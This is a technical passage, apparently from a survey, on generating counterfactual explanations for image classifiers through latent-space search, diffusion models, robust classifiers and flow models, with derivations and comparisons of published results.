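Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of the current image. The decoder's *Jacobian*, $J$, is a table of rates of change, with a row for each pixel and a column for each code value. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top g$, so one step changes the code by $\Delta z = \eta J^\top g$. If the step is small, the decoded image changes by

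$$\Delta x \approx J\,\Delta z = \eta\, J J^\top g$$

A plain gradient step on the pixels would change the image by $\eta g$. Searching in latent space therefore multiplies the input gradient by $JJ^\top$, to a first approximation.

Dombrowski and colleagues derive this result and use the singular value decomposition $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ to show what the matrix does. Since $JJ^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$, the change is

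$$\Delta x \approx \eta \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, (u_i^\top g)\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of pixel changes, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the image changes in that pattern when the code moves one unit in the matching direction. A pattern that the decoder cannot produce drops out, even if it would raise the score a lot. The remaining patterns shrink if the decoder produces them weakly and grow if it produces them strongly.

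Suppose a decoder has a smile pattern with $\sigma = 10$ and a noise pattern with $\sigma = 0.1$, and the classifier is 100 times as sensitive to the noise. A pixel step changes the noise 100 times as much as the smile. A latent step multiplies the smile's change by 100 and the noise's by 0.01, so the smile changes 100 times as much as the noise.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained normalizing flow, the factors for directions leading away from the data manifold shrink towards zero as the data lie closer to it. For autoencoders and GANs, the proof also assumes that the decoder can produce all the data. They tested this on points along a helix in three dimensions, where they could measure the distance to the manifold exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 when the search moved the point directly and 0.01 when it moved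 the code.

The derivation assumes small, plain gradient steps. Adam rescales the step for each code value separately, so the weights $\sigma_i^2$ no longer apply exactly, but the search can still make only changes that the decoder can produce.

The weights also depend on how the generative model arranges its codes. For example, one decoder for two-value inputs might turn the code $(a, b)$ into the point $(a, b)$, while another turns it into $(a, 3b)$. Both can produce every point in the plane. If the input gradient is (1, 0.6), the search moves in the direction (1, 0.6) with the first decoder and (1, 5.4) with the second. The first search mostly changes the first input value and the second mostly changes the second, even though the classifier is the same, so any latent counterfactual depends partly on the decoder.

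Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, warn that a search can take an unnatural path if it ignores the decoder's nonlinearity. They measure the length of a step in the latent space by how much it changes the decoder's output and the classifier's output. They tested this method on tabular data.

Replacing $JJ^\top$ with $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$ would correct for the decoder alone by giving equal weight to every pattern the decoder can produce. In the example, both decoders would then give the direction (1, 0.6). But for a flow, $J$ is square and invertible, so this matrix is the identity and the search takes the same steps as a pixel search. The uneven weights in $JJ^\top$ bias the explanation, but they also keep a flow's counterfactuals from turning into adversarial noise.

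### One classifier and two decoders

The two-input classifier on which FGSM failed has the margin $m = 0.5 - x_1 - 0.6x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, and its prediction changes when $m$ becomes negative. A latent search can start from the same point, (0, 0), and take steps of 0.25 along the gradient of $-m$.

Suppose realistic inputs lie on a line, and the decoder turns a single number $z$ into the point $(z, 0.2z)$. Along this line, $m = 0.5 - 1.12z + 0.4z^2$.

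| Step | Code $z$ | Decoded point | Margin | Slope of $-m$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.28 | (0.28, 0.056) | 0.218 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.504 | (0.504, 0.101) | 0.037 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.683 | (0.683, 0.137) | −0.078 | |

The answer changes at the third step, where the search overshoots the boundary at $z = 0.557$ by more than a fifth. Shorter steps would stop closer to it. The formula for $\Delta x$ gives the same first move, since $JJ^\top g$ is (1.12, 0.224) and a quarter of that is (0.28, 0.056).

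Now suppose the decoder produces $(z, z)$ instead. The margin becomes $0.5 - 1.6z + 2z^2$, and the first step takes the code to 0.4. The slope there is zero, so the search stays there, with a margin of 0.18. This is the lowest margin on the line, so no step size or starting point would lead the search to an error. BIM, starting from the same point, reaches an error at its fourth step, at (0.8, 0), which this decoder cannot produce.

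An attack can therefore succeed where no realistic counterfactual exists, so a failed latent search is not evidence that a classifier is robust. A failed search also does not prove that no realistic counterfactual exists, because the decoder may not cover all realistic inputs and, on a real network, the search may have stopped at a local optimum.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) showed a similar contrast in *xGEMs*, using data on a parabola and a classifier with a straight boundary. Their latent search followed the parabola across the boundary, while an ordinary attack crossed the boundary well away from the parabola.

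### Digits and faces

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on MNIST digits and on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels.

For the digits, training of a small convolutional network was stopped after one pass through the data, at 97% accuracy, so that it would still make enough errors to study. A variational autoencoder compressed each 784-pixel image into 64 numbers. Its training penalised bright pixels and rough edges, which probably partly explains why the results look clean.

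One counterfactual started from a 6 that the network had classified as a 0. The search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the network classified the image as a 6. Another search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. The Euclidean search in the previous section missed this kind of readable change. Goldwasser and Hooker also used the method to explain errors. They interpreted the network's classification of one 7 as a 1 as a result of its tip dipping down, and of one 8 as a 1 as a result of its base not closing. They did not test whether other people would draw the same conclusions from the pictures.

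For the faces, Goldwasser and Hooker trained four five-layer networks to predict whether a person was smiling, young, male or attractive, with test accuracies of 91%, 87%, 90% and 80%. The figure for "young" is less impressive than it looks, because about 75% of the faces have that label. Their generative model was a GAN, StyleGAN3. They started from a version trained on other faces and trained it for three more days on four graphics cards. To make the counterfactuals, they moved classifier scores below 0.5 up to 0.75, and the rest down to 0.25.

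StyleGAN3 has no encoder, so a code for each photograph had to be found by optimisation, which did not always work. In three examples, the reconstruction changed the person's profile, eyes or hair before the counterfactual search began. Dombrowski and colleagues had similar trouble with a GAN, which failed to reproduce an arm and altered busy backgrounds. They showed the decoded original next to the counterfactual and computed the difference between those two images, which separates the changes made by the search from reconstruction errors.

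Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare their method with a wide range of others. They explain that they wanted the method that was easiest to implement, not the one with the best images. Their one comparison was with InterFaceGAN, a face-editing method that fits a linear classifier with weights $\beta$ to the codes and then moves the code along $\beta$. To change that classifier's probability from $p$ to $p'$, it needs a single step of $\eta'\beta$, where

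$$\eta' = \frac{\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\|\beta\|_2^2}$$

Goldwasser and Hooker judged their own counterfactuals better for youth and attractiveness, but the two methods explained different classifiers. On those two labels, their networks were about three percentage points more accurate than the linear classifiers, and they acknowledge that this may explain the difference. The experiments show that the method can produce convincing images, but not how often it does or whether it outperforms the alternatives.

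### Scoring what changed

It can be hard to say what differs between two similar faces. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore trained a predictor $g_a$ for each attribute $a$, such as lipstick or facial hair, and scored the change in its output:

$$\phi_a(x, x') = \frac{1}{R_a}\big(g_a(x') - g_a(x)\big)$$

Here $R_a$ is the range of values the attribute can take, which is 1 for a yes-or-no label. If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. If head angle can range over 180 degrees and the head turns by 45, the score is 0.25 or −0.25, depending on the direction. For CelebA, the predictors were logistic regressions on the codes of 10,000 images, which take much less computation to train than a separate image network for each attribute.

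To describe a classifier's overall behaviour, the scores for $n$ images have to be combined, but some counterfactuals raise the classifier's score and others lower it. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore reverse the sign for those that lower it:

$$\psi_a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\phi_a(x_i, x_i')$$

The sign $s_i$ is 1 when the search raised the score (because the original was below 0.5) and −1 when the search lowered it.

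Suppose lipstick scores +0.4 when one face becomes "young" and −0.6 when another stops being "young". The plain sum is −0.2, which suggests a slight negative link between lipstick and youth. The signed sum is 1.0, which correctly shows that lipstick and youth went together both times. In averages over 100 faces, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the leading attributes for youth, attractiveness and femininity.

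The scores cover only labeled attributes. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the person's hair became noticeably shorter, but this change had no score because CelebA has no label for hair length. The nearest label is wavy hair, which was among the top attributes for gender. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the classifier relied on waves when it relied on length.

Goldwasser and Hooker say that, to their knowledge, their work is the first to attach importance scores to image counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues had already measured the change in one attribute in their 2018 paper, *xGEMs*. They trained one hair-colour classifier on all faces with black or blond hair, and another on a biased set in which all the black-haired people were male and all the blond people were female. They then used a separate gender classifier to count how often changing the hair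 colour also changed the person's apparent gender. This happened for 17.0% of faces with the first classifier and 43.2% with the second. For blond women, the rates were 4.8% and 50.2%.

The measure therefore detected the bias, but even the first classifier's counterfactuals changed the apparent gender of 45.5% of black-haired men, probably because the data contain few blond men and the decoder therefore tends to make a face more feminine as it makes the hair blonder. An attribute can change because the classifier relies on it or because the generative model ties it to something else, and the score alone does not show which. Comparing two classifiers through the same decoder, as Joshi and colleagues did, gives a much better indication of what a classifier relies on.

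### Earlier versions of the search

Goldwasser and Hooker's counterfactual method runs almost the same loop as several earlier ones. They write that it is the first to imitate attacks that build examples through iterative gradient ascent, and they contrast it with earlier methods that minimise a loss with a distance penalty.

| Method | Year | Distance penalty | When the search stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
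| xGEMs | 2018 | Yes | The label changes |
| REVISE | 2019 | Yes | The label changes |
| Latent-CF | 2020 | No | The score is within a tolerance of the target |
| Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals | 2024 | No | The score passes the target |
| Counterfactual Attacks | 2025 | No | The score reaches the target |

*REVISE* comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They wanted to tell people how to improve an unfavourable decision, such as a refusal of credit. REVISE encodes the person's data and takes gradient steps on the code to minimise

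$$\ell\big(f(G(z)), 1\big) + \lambda\, c\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

where 1 stands for the favourable decision and $c$ is a distance. For attributes that a person cannot change, such as age, they propose training the generative model to take these as given, so that the search cannot alter them.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on clients whom a classifier predicted would default on their credit. For one client, an earlier method for linear classifiers recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010. REVISE spread smaller changes over several features, but with a neural network as the classifier, it proposed a highest bill of 1,549 over the past six months and a latest bill of 2,060. They point out that these values are inconsistent, since the highest bill cannot be lower than the latest one. The decoder had learned roughly how the features vary together, but not the exact rule that connects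 them.

REVISE can also produce unrealistic images. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) used it to try to turn a handwritten 5 into a 1. The classifier gave the result a probability of at least 0.99 for "1", but the image did not look like any digit. They trace this to the gap between the training images of different digits, where a classifier can place its boundary almost anywhere. The autoencoder compresses that gap into a thin layer of the latent space, next to the codes for realistic digits. A short step can move the search into this layer, where the probability rises so steeply that the search stops before it reaches a real 1.

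In another case, turning a 3 into an 8, a version of REVISE that used 50 classifiers spent more than 200 steps at a local optimum and returned an unrealistic image. Theobald and colleagues got better results by training the classifier on the latent codes. This helps someone designing a new classifier, but it cannot explain an existing one that takes images as input.

*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) removed the distance penalty to create a simple baseline, and described REVISE as very similar. The paper compared this baseline with gradient descent on the original features, with and without Wachter and colleagues' weighted Manhattan distance, and with Prototype, a slower method that pulls the input towards typical examples of the target class. One task was to turn handwritten 4s into 9s and the reverse. The other was to find changes that would make a classifier predict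 that a Lending Club borrower would repay.

The typicality score in the table measures how common each feature's new value is in the target class, averaged over the features. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Digits: typicality | Digits: pixels changed | Digits: seconds | Loans: typicality | Loans: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent on features | 0.1048 | 96.9% | 0.32 | 0.0387 | 0.72 |
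| The same, with weighted Manhattan distance | 0.1314 | 46.5% | 0.41 | 0.0387 | 1.09 |
| Prototype | 0.1294 | 15.5% | 7.30 | 0.0407 | 2.57 |
| Latent-CF, plain autoencoder | 0.1326 | 29.7% | 1.38 | 0.0431 | 0.21 |
| Latent-CF, variational autoencoder | 0.1332 | 29.4% | 1.30 | 0.0405 | 0.25 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that latent search consistently gives the most typical results. But its lead on digits is small, because the weighted distance achieves most of the same improvement without a generative model. On loans, the version with a variational autoencoder scored slightly below Prototype. The score also treats each feature separately, so an image can score well if each pixel is ordinary, even when the pixels don't form a recognisable digit.

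For one borrower with an income of $88,800, gradient descent on the features raised income to $177,800, while Latent-CF raised it to $99,000 and improved the credit score more. On average, gradient descent raised income by 58% and Latent-CF by 24%. Latent-CF's suggestions could still be odd. For another borrower, it raised the credit score from 589 to 656 but also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%.

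Dombrowski and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2022, almost three years before Goldwasser and Hooker's appeared. Their algorithm encodes the image, follows the gradient of the target class's probability and stops once that probability passes a threshold, usually 0.99. They ran it mainly with flows, but also with a variational autoencoder and GANs. They note that REVISE reduces to this algorithm when $\lambda$ goes to zero.

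They also compared the two methods on CelebA, using the same flow and classifier. A larger $\lambda$ kept the image closer to the original, but the search took longer, and a separately trained classifier was less likely to label the hair as blond. This supports Goldwasser and Hooker's decision to omit the penalty.

Other researchers had borrowed directly from attacks. In 2021, Schut and colleagues adapted an iterative attack that changes only the most influential pixels, and in 2023 Jeanneret and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD without a budget, passing the image through a diffusion model at each step. Goldwasser and Hooker's claim to be first is wrong even when read narrowly, because Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals uses gradient ascent with no distance penalty. They cite none of the earlier methods in the table. Their more distinctive contributions are scoring many attributes at once and using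 StyleGAN3 unmodified.

Researchers are still developing both approaches. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) builds on attacks such as PGD. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to guide a pretrained generative model throughout its conversion of noise into an image, instead of adjusting one finished latent code.

### Looking for several explanations

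Each of these searches returns a single counterfactual, which may be obvious. For example, a smile classifier changes its prediction when an edit adds a smile to a face, as its developer would already expect. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls such counterfactuals trivial. Its method, *DiVE*, looks for several different changes and tries to include some that reveal a fault in the classifier, such as a change of hair colour that makes it predict a smile.

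DiVE uses a variational autoencoder trained so that each code value controls, as far as possible, a separate feature of the image. It searches for $n$ changes to the code, $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$, by minimising a loss with three parts. The first rewards the intended answer from the classifier. The second penalises large changes to the image and to the code. The third penalises changes that point along the same line in latent space:

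$$L_{\text{div}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{\varepsilon_i^\top \varepsilon_j}{\|\varepsilon_i\|_2\, \|\varepsilon_j\|_2} \right)^2}$$

This part is zero when all the changes are at right angles to one another. But several code values may affect a smile, so the search could still return several kinds of smile. To prevent this, Rodríguez and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_z \ln p(y|z)\; \nabla_z \ln p(y|z)^\top\big]$$

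Each diagonal entry measures how strongly one code value affects the classifier's answer, averaged over many images. The other entries show which code values tend to affect it together. The full version of DiVE uses these entries to sort the code values into groups, and each explanation may change only one group. If the values that control the mouth end up in one group, explanations that use the other groups have to change the answer in some other way.

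Rodríguez and colleagues count an explanation as non-trivial if it changes the classifier's prediction and the new prediction differs from that of a second network, trained on a much larger set of faces. If the second network's prediction is correct, the classifier has misclassified the image, which makes the image an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. The explanations that would help a developer most are therefore images misclassified because of a change that people can see.

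The table gives the results for a classifier that predicts whether a person is young. Progressive Exaggeration is an earlier method that trains a GAN on the classifier's outputs. The improved xGEMs uses DiVE's network design for its encoder and decoder.

| Method | Attributes changed, average | Non-trivial explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.12% |
| Improved xGEMs | 6.92 | 18.56% |
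| Improved xGEMs with separated features | 6.70 | 34.62% |
| DiVE without Fisher information | 4.81 | 43.51% |
| DiVE, code values sorted by influence alone | 4.82 | 42.99% |
| DiVE, code values grouped by joint influence | 4.58 | 51.07% |

Training the autoencoder to separate features added 16 percentage points. Sorting the code values by influence alone did not help on this test, but grouping them added about eight points. Progressive Exaggeration changes fewer attributes than the full version of DiVE, although the paper describes the latter as the method that changes the fewest.

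Rodríguez and colleagues also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features extracted by a trained network. Lower scores are better. For the smile classifier, DiVE scored 29.4, compared with 35.8 for Progressive Exaggeration and 66.9 for the improved xGEMs. Most of DiVE's advantage came from how its decoder was trained. With a decoder trained to match pixels instead of a network's features, it scored 55.9. Later methods do far better, and Jeanneret and colleagues reported 1.27 for the same attribute.

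DiVE was less successful at measuring the size of a known bias. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on faces chosen so that all the men smiled and none of the women did. They estimated that explanations of this classifier should change the person's apparent gender 75% of the time when adding a smile and 67% when removing one. DiVE's explanations did so only 22% and 36% of the time, and the other two methods also fell far short. For a classifier trained without this bias, the expected figures were 4% and 0%, and DiVE's were 10% and 7%. DiVE's explanations could therefore show which classifier was more biased, but they greatly understated the size of that classifier's bias.

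## Keeping changes realistic with robust classifiers, diffusion and flow models

A latent search produces realistic changes only if the decoder cannot reproduce adversarial noise, and newer decoders often can. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) reports that searching the codes of an autoencoder from a modern image generator produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. That autoencoder preserves fine detail very well, so it can probably preserve noise too.

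Other remedies are to attack a classifier that has cleaner gradients, to filter the attack through a diffusion model, or to train a flow model that maps images from one class to another.

### Attacking a robust classifier

A robust classifier's output stays the same under small changes to the input, so an attack has to make a larger change, which people can usually see. Santurkar and colleagues used this property in 2019 to generate images with only a robust classifier, and Boreiko and colleagues used it in 2022 to make counterfactuals for ImageNet photographs.

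The handwritten 4 from the section on pixel space shows why adversarial training helps. Its score for "9" started at −3. Ten pixels in the gap at the top had weights of 0.3, and 600 background pixels had weights of 0.05. Raising all of these pixels by 0.1 adds 3.3 to the score, so a faint haze turns the 4 into a "9". If adversarial training reduces the background weights to zero, the same haze adds only 0.3. Whatever distance the search uses, it can then reach a tie only by making all ten gap pixels fully white, which draws the missing stroke.

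The example also shows the main drawback, which is that the robust classifier's neat counterfactual doesn't explain the first classifier. Ten elevenths of the first classifier's response to the haze came from the background, and the counterfactual doesn't show this. A company using the first classifier could switch to the robust one, but would probably lose some accuracy.

Boreiko and colleagues' method, SVCE, maximises the target class's probability within a budget on

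$$\|\delta\|_{1.5} = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^{1.5}\Big)^{2/3}$$

This norm is a compromise between the Manhattan and Euclidean distances. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) found that SVCE often needed a large budget to reach 90% confidence, and that the images then often looked unrealistic.

### ACE: an attack through a diffusion filter

Jeanneret and colleagues wanted to explain ordinary classifiers without changing their weights. Their 2023 method, ACE, puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier during the attack.

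1. Copy the photograph and add a little random noise. If $n$ is standard normal noise, the noisy image is $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$, where $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. For small face images, ACE goes to level 5 of 50.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, one level at a time.
3. Run the classifier on the cleaned image. Compute the loss on the target class and add a penalty for distance from the photograph.
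4. Backpropagate through the classifier and all the denoising steps to the pixels of the copy, and take a signed PGD step that lowers the loss.
5. Return to the first step, for 50 iterations in total.
6. Find where the result differs most from the photograph, and widen that region slightly to make a mask.
7. Add noise to the result and denoise it again. Before each denoising step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy version of the photograph.

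The noise hides faint patterns. If $a_t$ is 0.99 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, while an adversarial change of 4/255 is 0.03 on that scale. The diffusion model tends to replace such a pattern with ordinary texture, but a change to the shape of a mouth is large enough to remain after denoising. Only changes that remain can lower the loss, so the gradient points mainly towards them.

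The last two steps limit side effects. In an attack on a smile classifier, for example, the diffusion model might also alter the person's hair. On CelebA, masking and repainting reduced the average number of changed facial attributes from 3.48 to 2.94.

The attack fools the classifier and the filter together, so the finished image may not fool the classifier alone. Jeanneret and colleagues also found that the *flip rate*, the share of counterfactuals that receive the intended answer (also called validity), depends somewhat on the exact filter. For smile counterfactuals, it was 99.97% when they cleaned the results with the shortened denoising schedule used in the attack, and 93.37% when they used the full schedule.

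ACE did much worse on ImageNet, where Jeanneret and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with three pairs of animal classes. Flip rates ranged from 47% to 97%. For zebras and sorrel horses, the rate was 47% with a Manhattan penalty and 81% with a Euclidean one. The Manhattan penalty produces smaller, more local edits, which may not be enough to turn one animal into another.

Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals for "old" added a frown, so they photographed one person before and after frowning. The classifier's answer changed from "young" to "old". Another set of counterfactuals led them to test a person with high cheekbones, whom the classifier wrongly labelled as smiling. The counterfactuals revealed real weaknesses in the classifier, but each weakness was tested on only one person, so it is unclear how common they are.

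ACE is slow because each explanation takes about 500 passes through the diffusion model. The Carlini and Wagner attack and plain gradient steps each worked as well as PGD in ACE but needed twice as many iterations.

### DVCE: borrowing a robust gradient

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, steers the diffusion model while it removes the noise. It adds noise to the photograph up to level 100 of 200 and then denoises it. At each level, it estimates the clean image in a single step:

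$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\hat{n}(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

Here $\hat{n}$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. DVCE then shifts the image along two gradients, one that raises the target class's probability on $\hat{x}_0$ and one that reduces the Manhattan distance to the photograph. It scales both to length one before weighting them, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.

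With an ordinary classifier, this changed the photograph very little and produced something like an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a robust classifier as a guide. Let $v$ be the ordinary classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust one's. If they are within 30 degrees of each other, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto a cone of 30 degrees around $v$, which gives the direction

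$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. A small step along $u$ also raises the ordinary classifier's score, because $u$ is only 30 degrees from $v$. Augustin and colleagues write that the projected step always does so, but their formula reverses the step if the two gradients are more than 120 degrees apart. This is probably rare, since unrelated directions in a space with so many pixels are nearly at right angles.

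Farid and colleagues object that the robust classifier affects the explanation, and the geometry supports this objection. A step of length one on the edge of the cone moves 0.87 along the ordinary classifier's gradient and 0.5 in a direction that comes entirely from the robust classifier. The first part alone produces almost no visible change, so the second probably contributes much of what a person sees. The picture may therefore show a feature that the robust classifier uses but the ordinary one barely uses.

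Augustin and colleagues' main measurements do not show whether the cone solves this problem, because the classifier was a robust ResNet-50, which does not need it. On that classifier, DVCE's images were more realistic than SVCE's, with FIDs of 17.6 and 25.6 (lower is better), but their average Manhattan distance from the original was about two and a half times as large. Participants in a 20-person study judged 62.0% of DVCE's changes and 48.4% of SVCE's to be meaningful. These results are good evidence for using a diffusion model.

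### Latent diffusion with a filter on the gradient

Farid and colleagues tried to avoid the helper. Their method, LDCE, runs diffusion on an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels, and uses a large pretrained model such as Stable Diffusion. These models can denoise an image with or without a class name or text prompt. The difference between the two noise estimates shows how the model would make the image more like the target class.

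At each denoising step, LDCE measures the angle between that difference and the classifier's gradient at every position in the code, and sets the gradient to zero wherever the angle is above a threshold. The diffusion model can therefore remove parts of the classifier's gradient but does not add a class direction of its own.

The table shows Farid and colleagues' results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The split FID (sFID) compares the counterfactuals with a separate set of photographs, because leaving most pixels unchanged improves the ordinary FID.

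| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Manhattan distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 29.0 | 6,453 |
| LDCE without the gradient filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 27.1 | 12,337 |
| LDCE, filter based on class names | 83.1% | 14.0 | 19.3 | 12,375 |
| LDCE, filter based on text | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.5 | 11,577 |

The class-based filter made the images considerably more realistic but lowered the flip rate by 15 percentage points. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, but the filter can also remove real information about the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the diffusion model does not associate snow with "husky", the filter blocks the change that would reveal this shortcut.

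The text-based version is easier to apply to new data because its diffusion model was not trained on ImageNet, though Farid and colleagues tuned its settings on 10 to 20 examples for each dataset. They warn that general image models may do poorly on specialised data, such as medical scans.

LDCE is faster than the earlier diffusion methods. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, its text-based version took 156 seconds for four images, while DVCE took 210 seconds for four and ACE took 184 seconds for one.

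Farid and colleagues also used LDCE to investigate ResNet-50's errors. In one misclassified photograph of a young bald eagle, LDCE changed the classification to "bald eagle" by giving the bird an adult's white head. They then collected 50 more photographs of young bald eagles, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. This result makes the explanation more convincing than the edited picture alone would, because it confirmed a prediction about new photographs.

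### Pruning the gradient and steering it

Two methods from 2025 restrict what the attack may change. ECED, introduced in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025), chooses the region before the attack, whereas ACE chooses it afterwards.

1. Make a heat map of the regions that led the classifier to its original answer, and keep those above a threshold of 0.5. Treat the rest as background.
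2. Fine-tune the decoder and the background's code so that the decoder reproduces the background accurately.
3. Add noise to the code, denoise it with Stable Diffusion and decode it.
4. Compute the classifier's loss on the target class and backpropagate to the code.
5. Set the gradient to zero everywhere in the background, update the code, and repeat from the third step.

Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient is less than 90 degrees from the full one, because pruning only removes components. A small enough step therefore still lowers the loss, unless pruning has removed the whole gradient, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the search will reach the target class. In their test on 100 images, every counterfactual succeeded with a threshold of 0.5, and 95% succeeded with 0.7, which leaves a smaller region to edit.

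The table compares three methods on the same classifier, ResNet-50, and the same ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the flip rate in per cent, followed by the sFID.

| Method | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE, Manhattan penalty | 47.0 / 122.7 | 77.0 / 100.5 | 85.0 / 156.7 |
| ACE, Euclidean penalty | 81.0 / 98.4 | 95.0 / 102.5 | 97.0 / 160.4 |
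| LDCE, class names | 88.0 / 107.2 | 100.0 / 91.8 | 99.0 / 140.7 |
| ECED | 98.5 / 97.8 | 100.0 / 76.6 | 100.0 / 71.2 |

ECED has the best score or ties for it in every column, and it is much more realistic on the cats. Small differences mean little because the groups used different image sizes, 512 by 512 pixels for ECED and 256 by 256 for LDCE, and sFID also depends on how the images are split. Luu and colleagues' other comparisons are weaker. Their ImageNet results for DVCE come from a vision transformer. On the face dataset CelebA-HQ, they attacked a VGG-16 network, but the figures they quote for ACE come from a DenseNet-121.

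ECED took about 150 seconds per image on an A100 card. Luu and colleagues compare this with 184 seconds for ACE and 52 for DVCE, but those two figures match Farid and colleagues' timings on the RTX 3090, a slower card. ECED can also miss evidence outside the heat map. If a classifier outputs "cheetah" only when the image contains a savannah, a search that is restricted to editing the cougar cannot show this.

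*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* introduces CECAS, which divides the classifier's internal features into "causal" ones, which determine the label, and "spurious" ones, which only occur alongside it. A variational autoencoder learns this division, and a small auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part. Each PGD step follows the sign of the sum of two gradients, one that moves the image towards the target class and one that keeps the auxiliary classifier's output unchanged. Like ACE, CECAS runs the attack through a diffusion model and repaints the area outside a mask.

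On CelebA-HQ, with a DenseNet-121 as the classifier, the CECAS paper reports flip rates of 97.85% for smiling and 96.15% for age. Its researchers got 77.50% and 63.45% when they ran ACE, whereas Jeanneret and colleagues report at least 95% for ACE on these data. ACE's realism scores also differ between the new run and the published results. For smiling, CECAS has an sFID of 26.6, which is better than the 38.2 from the new run of ACE but worse than ACE's published 20.2 and 22.0. The advantage of CECAS over ACE may therefore come from how the researchers ran ACE.

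On the three ImageNet pairs, CECAS had flip rates of 93.33%, 100% and 83.33%, compared with 76.67%, 76.67% and 80.00% for the new run of ACE. All six figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each pair was tested on only about 30 images. If so, the difference on the cats (83.33% against 80.00%) would be a single image.

CECAS also has a conceptual limitation, in that it is better suited to finding realistic changes that should alter a classifier's answer than to finding the changes that do. When the researchers gave more weight to keeping spurious features fixed, the flip rate fell steadily, and they concluded that shortcuts had caused many of the earlier flips. If so, the classifier relies on those shortcuts, and an explanation should show them. The paper criticises ACE for putting dark patches on some women's chins to make them look "old", and attributes the patches to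 a link between beards and age in the photographs of men. If the classifier learned that link, the patches are ugly but accurately show what it does.

### Flow models

A flow model can learn the route between classes in advance, so that the search depends less on the classifier's gradient, or not at all. In *flow matching*, a network learns a velocity that carries points from one distribution to another. Training picks a starting point $z_0$, an end point $z_1$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict $z_1 - z_0$ at the point

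$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

Afterwards, a program can follow the learned velocity in small steps, forwards or backwards.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the codes of an existing generative model. The flow starts from random noise and ends at the codes of images, with the explained classifier's label as an extra input. To make a counterfactual, the method runs the flow backwards under the current label, which removes information about that class, and then forwards under the target label.

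Suppose, for example, that each digit's code is a single number, normally distributed around −2 for 4s and around 2 for 9s, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A 4 with the code −1.5 is 0.5 above its class average. Running the flow backwards gives 0.5, and running it forwards as a 9 gives 2.5, which is also 0.5 above the average for 9s. If that half unit represents the slant of the handwriting, the 9 has the same slant as the 4.

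LeapFactual usually makes many partial moves of this kind and stops as soon as the classifier outputs the target label. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a person could provide them instead. An optional second stage strengthens the features of the target class even after the label has changed.

Cao and colleagues argue that gradient-based searches often stall because the gradient becomes very small, especially when the target class is far away and other classes lie between. On handwritten digits, a latent gradient search reached the target class 82.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% for LeapFactual and 99.1% with the second stage. Stroke thickness should stay the same, and its average relative error was 0.17 for the gradient search and 0.08 for LeapFactual. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of attack objectives showed that stalling also depends on the loss.

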